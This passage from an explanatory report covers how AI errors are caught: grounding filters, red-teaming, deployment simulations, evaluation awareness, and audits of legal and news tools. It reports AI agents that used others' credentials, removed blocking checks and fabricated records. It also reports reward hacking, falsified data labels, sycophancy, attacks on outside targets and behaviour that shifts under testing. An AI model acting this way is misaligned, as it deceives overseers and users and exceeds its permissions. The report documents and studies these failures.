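In the usual grounding check, as Cherif describes it, the software splits the answer into separate claims. A model trained to recognise logical implication then estimates whether the source supports each claim, contradicts it or does neither. This can catch an error that the answering model repeats every time. If the source gives a birthday in October, the check can reject "3 July" however confident the answering model is.

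The check tests whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. A false claim can pass if the source is outdated, and a true claim can fail if the search misses the right document. The software can also drop a qualifier when it splits a sentence, for example by turning "He was probably born in July" into "He was born in July".

Conflicting sources are a particular problem. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a filter from three signals, each scored from 0 to 1. *A* is the agreement between three answers to the same question. *P* is how similar the answer remains when the question is reworded. *C* is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the source text. The filter calculates

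support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) ÷ 3

and blocks the answer if the result is above 0.55. In ten of the test questions, two sources contradicted each other and the right response was to abstain. The filter let through answers to seven of the ten from both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

The models had picked one source and repeated its claim. Their answers were consistent, and the words appeared in the text. In the cases that got through, agreement was at least 0.67, stability at least 0.46 and coverage at least 0.26. Even if all three were at their lowest, the deficit would be 1 − 1.39 ÷ 3 = 0.54, just below the limit. Adding a grounding signal didn't help because one of the sources supported the answer. Checking every source for contradictions might have caught the conflict.

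Telling these two models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient caught all ten conflicts, but the models also declined to answer one of the ten questions that had a clear answer. The percentages are rough because the experiment used only ten questions of each kind and models from 2024 or earlier. Hintsanen's measure of grounding is also cruder than a test of logical implication, because it only counts shared words. The experiment is better evidence of how such a filter can fail than of how often grounding checks fail in general.

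### Formal rules in narrow domains

In some domains a program can check an answer exactly. A calculator can recompute a sum, a compiler can reject code that breaks the programming language's rules, and a proof checker can test every step of a proof. These exact filters are consistent with the proofs about perfect filters. The result of such a check doesn't depend on how confident the model was or how often it repeated the answer.

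The hard part is translating ordinary language into something the program can test. Suppose a rule limits a medicine to eight tablets a day, and a chatbot recommends two tablets every four hours. That is up to 12 tablets in 24 hours, so the rule should block it. But the software first has to turn the sentence into a number. If a language model does this and misreads the advice as two tablets four times a day, the result is eight, and the rule lets the answer through even though the rule itself works correctly.

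People also have to write the rules and keep them up to date, which is practical for tax rates or dosage limits but not for every fact a general chatbot might mention. A rule catches only the errors it describes. A calendar rule would reject 31 June as a birthday, but it would accept 3 July as Kalai's birthday even though that date is wrong.

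## Red-teaming: what adversarial tests sample and leave out

The detector studies could count missed errors because researchers had graded the answers in advance. A developer preparing a release has no graded answers to the questions users will ask, so its testers look for failures by trying to cause them.

### How an exercise runs

Feffer and co-authors reviewed early exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024) and found little consistency in how they were run. The exercises differed in who did the testing, what developers did with the results, and what the aims were, which were often vague. The reviewers accepted that red-teaming can be valuable but warned against presenting it as a remedy for every risk.

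The GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, shows how a large developer now red-teams its models. OpenAI first decides what counts as a failure and which version to test. Its tests for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) covered biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI ran these tests on the model without the product's filters, so they measured only one layer of protection.

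The testers include people inside and outside the company and automated attackers, which are models trained to make other models fail. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra and ran it in six environments.

Some tests use fixed prompts, so every model faces the same ones. In others, the attacker reads each reply and adjusts the next attempt. A grader, usually a person or another model, then decides which replies are failures. The score also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks that plant malicious instructions in outside material. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated success rate of 8.5%, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each would have about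 a 0.6% chance of success against Astra.

Repeating the old prompts after developers have acted on the failures shows whether the known failures are gone, but a model could pass by learning those particular prompts. OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that had produced none of the training data. The same precaution would make sense when testing facts, since a model that now gets Kalai's birthday right may still invent other people's birthdays.

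Testers can also change the instructions and retest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated security tasks in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly.

### What testers look for

Few of these tests look for ordinary factual errors. Gray Swan tested whether planted instructions could redirect the model. AISI tested whether the model would attack outside targets or sabotage safety research, and Apollo tested whether it would deceive people or sabotage work. The card's section on hallucinations, two short paragraphs and a chart, covers only the test on user-flagged conversations, which is fixed and doesn't search for new kinds of error. The card also includes scores for answers to health questions,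 where accuracy matters, and checks for misleading reports about the model's own work.

Factual errors sometimes get more attention. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, OpenAI's report had separate sections on hallucination, jailbreaking, scheming and how models should prioritize conflicting instructions.

Even then, a bad result may not stop a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. This account fits Burt and colleagues' complaint that red-teaming neglects ordinary use.

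Factual errors are also harder for a tester to spot than dangerous instructions. If a model gives a wrong birthday, a tester who doesn't look it up will probably record a pass.

### One failure, or none

The best argument for red-teaming is that a single repeatable failure proves a model can fail that way, no matter how unusual the prompt was or how many attempts it took. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI now gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for faults. The agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. A model that fabricates records gives its user a false account of its work, so this kind of search can uncover some confident errors.

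Developers can also use the findings to improve models. After OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker, it scored 99.79% for resistance to planted instructions in an internal test, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's failure rate was about one-eighteenth of Sol's, though other differences between the models may have contributed.

Adversarial tests can also show large differences between products. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports Gray Swan's results for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a gap in the test instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the reward-hacking rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

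A test with no failures is harder to interpret. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives a simple rule:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't rule out 1,000 failures in a million answers. A developer would need about 3 million trials with no failures to lower the bound to one in a million.

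Apollo reported that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. It falsified none in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. The upper bound on the failure rate for those runs is 3 ÷ 20,000, or 0.015%, so there could still be as many as 150 failures in a million runs of the same kind.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If 3,000 prompts are light rewordings of 100 questions, and the model responds the same way to every version of a question, the test has only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3%. The rule also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If graders notice only half of the false answers, 3,000 passes give a bound of 0.2% rather than 0.1%, because the calculation limits only the failures they would have noticed.

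Above all, the test prompts have to resemble real use. Suppose 3,000 clean trials cover the kinds of question that make up 90% of what users ask, and the model is wrong on 20% of the rest. Even if its error rate on the covered questions is at the upper bound, the overall rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%

That is about 20,900 wrong answers in a million, rather than 1,000. More trials of the same kind would lower the first term but not the second, which is much larger. Prompts designed to cause failures can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use, so a developer who doesn't know how test prompts differ from ordinary ones can't tell whether a test rate is too high or too low.

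### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure can get past tests if none of them measures it, as happened with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew. The company released the update to ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

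The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It gives this account of the checks before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
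| Trial with a small number of users (A/B test) | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI then had to choose between favourable numbers and the unease of testers who couldn't support their concerns with measurements. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

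A larger trial would probably not have helped. The A/B test measured approval through ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and one of the new training rewards was also based on ratings. A model that had become better at pleasing people would therefore do well in the trial. The 3/n rule would not have helped either, because it can't limit the rate of failures that nobody counts. OpenAI's published rules already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test of whether the model followed them.

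Real use exposed the problem within days. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The case is more about release testing in general than red-teaming specifically. OpenAI says it red-teams frontier models and risky new products, and its account of this update includes no red-team results. The company has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to consider blocking a launch over hallucination, deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression.

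### Forecasting rare failures

A developer can get more information from each test question by measuring how close the model comes to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the probability that a question produces an unwanted answer, even if no such answer appears in the test. The steps are:

1. Collect a set of test questions, say 1,000.
2. For each one, calculate the probability of the unwanted answer from the model's token probabilities, or estimate it by sampling many answers.
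3. Take the ten highest probabilities and convert each probability *p* to the score −ln(−ln p).
4. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of the number of questions it takes, on average, to find one that high.
5. Extend the line to the number of questions expected after release.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in questions multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 0.01% chance of producing the unwanted answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so the factor is 0.75. The method then predicts a chance of about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 questions and about 2% for the worst of 100,000.

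Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the average error was about fiftyfold. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

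Small probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 questions has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this total risk could be high even when no single question was likely to cause a failure.

The forecasts still depend on the choice of questions. They assume that test questions and real questions come from the same pool. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that assumption is false, but they suggest using past conversations or a small trial release to make the test questions more like real ones.

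For ordinary factual errors, rarity is often a smaller problem than knowing which answers are wrong. GPT-5.5 answered 37% of the questions on AA-Omniscience wrongly, so a developer wouldn't need a forecast to find examples. Jones and colleagues could search for a chosen sentence or keyword, but a test for wrong birthdays needs the right date for every person.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make test prompts more realistic by taking them from past use. In a deployment simulation, they take conversations that people had with earlier models and let the new model write the next reply. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding tool. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation fixed and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final turn. A language model simulated the responses of outside tools, and a monitor model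 rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Because Astra had only 34 cases, its rate has a margin of error, from chance alone, of about 0.04% to 0.09%.

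Misbehaviour at levels 1 and 2 was far more common. The monitor flagged 13.62% of Astra's tasks (roughly 7,400) at these levels, and 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI lists overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success as typical low-severity misbehaviour. The card's headline comparison concerns the rare severe cases, so readers could easily overlook these low-severity ones, which are much closer to confident error.

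Estimates of misbehaviour can change with the sample of tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that an earlier simulation found severe misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.25% of tasks, nearly twice the rate in the Astra card. Both estimates used tasks from OpenAI staff. The card doesn't explain the difference, but OpenAI had changed both the sample and its categories of misbehaviour.

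The simulation also differs slightly from real use. When a model had to pick the original from a real record and one simulated with Astra, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. It would choose a perfect imitation 50% of the time. OpenAI warns that its staff use Codex differently from customers, so it treats the results as evidence about internal risk more than about the public product. Because only the final turn is new, the simulation can't show how a user would react to a false statement or build on it later.

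The monitor judged misbehaviour partly from the model's written reasoning, which may show no sign of error if the model sincerely reports a wrong date. A developer could use the same conversations to measure factual errors, but would have to add a grader with access to reliable sources.

### Proving what a guard covers

Some researchers try to replace sampling with proof. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) checked whether a guard classifier flags every point in a region, instead of testing texts one by one. This kind of classifier turns a text into a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. It flags the text if the score is above a threshold.

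They trained three classifiers to recognise toxic text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 toxic examples through each one, recorded the numbers just before the final score, and drew a box around them. The lowest total in a box is easy to find:

lowest total = Σ min(wᵢ × lᵢ, wᵢ × uᵢ) + b

Here wᵢ is the weight on the i-th number, lᵢ and uᵢ are the lowest and highest values of that number in the box, and b is the constant. If even this total is high enough to trigger a flag, the classifier flags everything in the box.

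Suppose the classifier takes two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1 and no constant. If the first ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4, the lowest total is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2. That converts to a score of 0.12, well below a threshold of 0.5, so the classifier does not cover the whole box.

All three classifiers had uncovered regions, whether the researchers used one large box or several small ones. These gaps remained even when the researchers lowered the threshold until the classifier caught every toxic example in the test set, so catching all of those examples did not mean that the classifier covered the whole region.

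But an uncovered point may not correspond to any text. In the example, the total is lowest when the first number is at its minimum and the second at its maximum, and perhaps no sentence produces that combination. Kezins and colleagues could not convert their uncovered points back into prompts. The boxes were also a rough description of toxicity. For the Llama classifier, a single box contained only 23% of new toxic examples.

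They therefore tried a second method, which describes the toxic examples as a probability distribution and gives more weight to likely combinations. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, certified coverage was 90% for the GPT-2 classifier, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% at the lower threshold, which would also flag more harmless text.

The boxes and the distributions both come from known examples, so the proof doesn't cover kinds of toxicity that the examples don't include. To apply the method to factual errors, a developer would need a region that contains false statements but not true ones. A sentence may produce very similar numbers with the right birthday and with a wrong one. The probes in the detector studies found some difference between right and wrong answers, but they worked less well on unfamiliar questions, so a region based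 on one subject might not fit another.

### Models that recognise tests

Even realistic prompts give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Developers call this evaluation awareness and usually measure it by looking for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning.

In some tests, models now often remark that they are being tested. OpenAI reports that Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment. In the deployment simulation, the rate of such remarks was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol,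 so stated awareness doesn't seem to explain Astra's advantage in that test.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its output. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that misbehaviour then increased in some cases, although the model still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe.

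The problem appears to be growing. The GPT-6.2 card reports more signs of test recognition in the new Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, so thezvi argues that people should assume later versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course.

Models can perform worse in a test than in real use, even when they often recognise the test. Infobae describes an OpenAI study from November 2026 that compared how six models behaved in a test called "Respecting Warnings" and in similar situations in real Codex use. The models remarked on being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

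The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test runs to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

These studies concern rule-breaking and deception, not wrong facts. Recognising a test can't help a model recall a birthday it never learned, but it might make the model say "I don't know" more often than it would to a user. A developer could check by asking the same factual questions in an obvious benchmark and in replayed conversations, then comparing how often the model abstains.

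## Audits and incident records of deployed products

Most of the tests described so far examine one model or one guardrail at a time. A finished product combines several components, such as a trained model, a search system and filters, and a person often reviews the answer before anyone relies on it.

Evidence on how these combinations perform comes mainly from audits and incident records. In an audit, researchers put a fixed set of questions to a product and grade every answer, which gives an error rate. An incident record collects failures that someone noticed and reported. It can show how an error got through in real use, but not how often the product was right.

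### Legal research tools in 2024

Legal research is a good subject for an audit because the answers cite cases and laws that a grader can look up. Legal publishers made strong promises about accuracy when they added language models to their products. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext claimed that its assistant did not make up facts, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that the company's method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". All of them relied on RAG with legal databases.

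In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims on three products in spring 2024, and a law journal published the study in 2025. They registered their 202 questions in advance so that nobody could suspect them of choosing ones the products had failed. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

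The researchers graded the answers by hand. A single false statement made an answer incorrect. If an answer was correct, they checked whether its sources supported its main claims. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Another grader regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed with 85% of them.

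| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI, but only because it rarely gave a complete answer. It searched a small collection of articles by the company's own lawyers, which didn't cover many of the questions. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated.

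Westlaw's error rate is high partly because its answers are longer and so contain more statements that could be false. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors were spread evenly over the text, a 350-word answer with Lexis's error rate per word would contain an error about 26% of the time. On that rough estimate, length explains about half of the gap between Lexis's 17% and Westlaw's 33%.

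All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a search tool. Westlaw's tool appears to have been based on GPT-4, so searching probably helped. But the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have added to its errors and exaggerated the benefit of searching.

### Real citations for false claims

One Lexis+ AI answer shows how a genuine citation can mislead. It cited *Byrd v. State* for the claim that a new Missouri law made unauthorised sleeping and camping on state land a misdemeanour. The court's opinion describes the law, but the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in that same case.

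A filter that only checks whether a cited case exists would pass this answer. A grounding check might also pass it if the search retrieved only the passage that describes the law. To catch the error, the checker has to cover the ruling as well and detect that it cancels the law described in the earlier passage.

The promise of hallucination-free citations was therefore true only in that the links led to real documents. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes the same problem, saying that AI answers from Westlaw and Lexis sound reasonable but often cite cases for principles those cases don't contain.

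One guardrail may have made errors harder to find. Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, and Magesh and colleagues never saw its AI tool cite a flagged case in the answers they graded. But the tool repeated statements from overruled cases without a citation. The researchers suspect that the tool wrote the text first and added citations afterwards, leaving out flagged cases. If so, the filter left the false statement in place and removed the citation that would have led a reader to the problem.

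### Newer audits of legal tools

Two later audits of legal tools gave very different results. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested features that compare laws across all 50 US states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. The answer key was based on a survey by attorneys at the US Department of Labor. Lexis+ AI answered 64% correctly and Westlaw AI 58%, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing.

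Westlaw AI found 91% of the legal provisions in the answer key, compared with 29% for Lexis+ AI, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong, compared with 31% for Lexis+ AI. When asked whether Alaska could recover overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment benefits, Westlaw AI wrongly answered yes and cited unrelated sections of the law.

The commercial products may have done better than these figures suggest. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background information. Some of the researchers had helped develop a competing tool, STARA, which scored 83%. When they checked STARA's apparent errors against the statutes, they found that the government attorneys had missed some laws, and STARA's score rose to 92%. They did not make the same correction for the other products, so some of the 596 "yes" answers from Westlaw AI that were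 marked wrong may have been right.

The other audit is more favourable. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, in July 2025 on 200 research questions supplied by law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy was 78% to 81% for the legal products and 80% for ChatGPT, which could search the web. The legal products scored an average of 6 points higher for citing suitable sources.

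Vals AI also had lawyers answer the questions without AI. They got 69% on an overall score that combined accuracy, sources and presentation, compared with 74% to 78% for the products. This comparison is useful because a product's error rate alone doesn't show whether it is better or worse than the alternative. The lawyers may have lost points for being brief, though, since they had fewer zero-scoring answers than the products.

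The choice of products probably raised the averages. Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a customer of Vals AI. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing, so the audit can't show whether Westlaw or Lexis had improved since 2024.

### News answers

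The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC led a much larger audit of answers about the news. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In June and July 2025, staff from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, evaluated more than 3,000 answers.

Reviewers found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI assistants' answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that had never made it. According to ASIS International, 81% of answers had a problem when minor ones are included. Some answers presented opinion or satire as fact.

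The rate of sourcing problems varies widely between products. The EBU and BBC report significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% of the answers from each of the other three assistants. The overall rate was 31%, so those three averaged about 17% if each of the four assistants gave a quarter of the answers.

The 45% isn't a rate of confident errors, because it counts answers with serious sourcing faults even if everything they say about the news is true. A guide that accompanies the study lists an over-confident tone among the faults of AI assistants, along with sycophancy and refusals to answer legitimate questions. The evaluators also had an interest in the outcome, because assistants use their employers' journalism and the EBU is pressing regulators to act. Their judgments may still be right, but outside graders would make the results more convincing.

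### Whether repeated audits show improvement

The news study repeated an earlier one and gives some evidence of improvement within months. In the BBC's first round, published in February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems. The comparable figure in the later round was 37%. The organisers said in 2025 that they were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

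Legal audits don't yet allow a comparison like this. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions in 2024 and 64% in the newer Stanford audit, but these figures don't show whether its accuracy changed, because the first is for open questions that needed citations and the second is for yes-or-no questions about one area of law, put to a different feature of the product. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) similarly criticizes evaluations across the field for appearing slowly, measuring different tasks and capturing particular tools at a single moment.

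Research on invented citations is less encouraging than the news study. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

Audits also go out of date, but people keep quoting them. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after Magesh and colleagues finished testing the first in April 2024. The UNC Law Library post *Handling Hallucinations* (June 2026) still uses their study's range of 17% to 33% to describe how often legal research systems hallucinate now, although the study can't show whether that range is still right.

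### Invented material in court filings

The best-known incident record is a database of court decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France. According to his *AI Hallucination Cases*, it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most involve invented citations. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

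Lawyers account for fewer of these cases than people who represent themselves. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October, of which 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. The record is much less informative about products, because only 117 of the 587 entries for lawyers named the AI tool. Of those 117, about 57 named ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may come first because more people use it.

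The database can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Suppose courts found errors in 100 of 10,000 such filings one year and in 150 of 20,000 the next. Cases would have risen by half, while the error rate would have fallen from 1% to 0.75%. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered, but the total can't show whether such errors are rare.

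Incident records also leave out errors that nobody noticed or reported. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions Noting Fake Cites* (2026) notes that courts miss some invented material and see some without remarking on it, and that many written decisions never reach the legal databases. Counts of the known cases also differ by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had attached a warning to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) describes a separate British list that reached 100 in October and includes both suspected and confirmed cases.

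Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports a company's analysis of 3,609 errors in US cases. Invented cases made up 53%, false descriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Invented cases are easier to catch than false descriptions, because an opponent who searches for an invented case finds nothing, while spotting a false description requires reading the real decision. False descriptions therefore probably make up more than 26% of the errors in filings.

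### Whether court cases are falling

The latest counts suggest the problem may have peaked. In April 2026, Charlotin said the rate was still increasing (KIOS, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026). By November, his figures showed 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools.

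Part of the fall may be due to a delay in adding cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Adding the first quarter's 462 gives at least 1,406 cases by the end of March. On 17 May the database listed 1,455, only 49 more, although courts had probably decided about half of the second quarter's 435 cases by then. About 175 decisions were evidently still missing, almost seven weeks after the first quarter ended. The third-quarter figure was only about eight weeks old when Robert reported it, so it could still rise considerably.

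The drop of about 6% from the first quarter to the second is less likely to disappear as more cases are added, since those quarters have had longer to accumulate them. Better models could explain the drop, but so could lawyers checking their citations more carefully after seeing colleagues fined, or judges being less inclined to write about a familiar problem. An incident count can't separate these causes. An audit that puts the same questions to successive versions of a product could at least test whether the product has improved.

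### How errors got past the checks

Individual cases are more useful for tracing which checks existed and why they failed. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in New York cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT to confirm the decisions, and when the court questioned them, they submitted what looked like copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

The judge attached one of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, which lawyers use to check cases, both imported the invented decision's full text, with links, and removed it within a few days. During that time, a program that searched either database for the case might have found it.

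Extra rounds of AI review don't reliably catch false citations. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a later New York case, a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. He then filed two more documents with false citations, and the judge ruled against his client by default. Looking up each case in a legal database would have exposed all 14.

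Deloitte's report for the Australian government also had a human review. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired the consulting firm to examine the system that enforces requirements on welfare recipients. The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025).

Deloitte explained in a letter, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released, that its client had approved a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. Near the end of the project, the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI platform, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. A model asked to complete a citation can invent the missing details.

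The letter lists several safeguards. Deloitte ran MyAssist in a private cloud, which protected confidential information but didn't check facts. Staff were trained on the limits of AI and the need to compare its output with the original sources. They also reviewed output before using it, correcting some errors but missing others. The letter doesn't specify whether anyone looked up each reference, which tool produced which error, or whether either tool had a filter for false statements.

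Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) gave a less favourable account in a letter of apology to the department, accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two letters are compatible if a review took place but fell short of the firm's rules. Neither gives enough detail to tell whether a proper review would have caught all the errors.

The client also missed the error. A welfare academic noticed citations in the report that appeared to be wrong and contacted a journalist. The journalist's questions reached Deloitte on 22 August, seven weeks after the date of the report. According to a statement by the Greens (2025), an Australian political party, the finance department learned of the errors from the press, and the refund was 97,587 Australian dollars, or 22% of the 440,000-dollar contract.

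After the journalist's enquiry, Deloitte's second review found errors beyond those the journalist had asked about, and the department published a corrected report on 3 October 2025. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that the department replaced that version too, on 3 February 2026. The notice gives only "identified corrections" as the reason, so it isn't clear whether the errors corrected in February also came from AI.

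## Reader experiments: whether people notice confident errors

Many products leave the last check to the user, often with an on-screen notice that AI can make mistakes. Users can miss errors even when something is at stake, as in the court filings with invented citations. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF. Experiments on readers measure how often people miss errors and whether presenting answers differently helps.

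### Model confidence and readers' trust

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's internal confidence in an answer, readers' estimates of the chance that it was right, and whether it was right. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, but didn't see the model's probabilities. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so many of the answers were wrong.

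| Model and questions | Answers that were right | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

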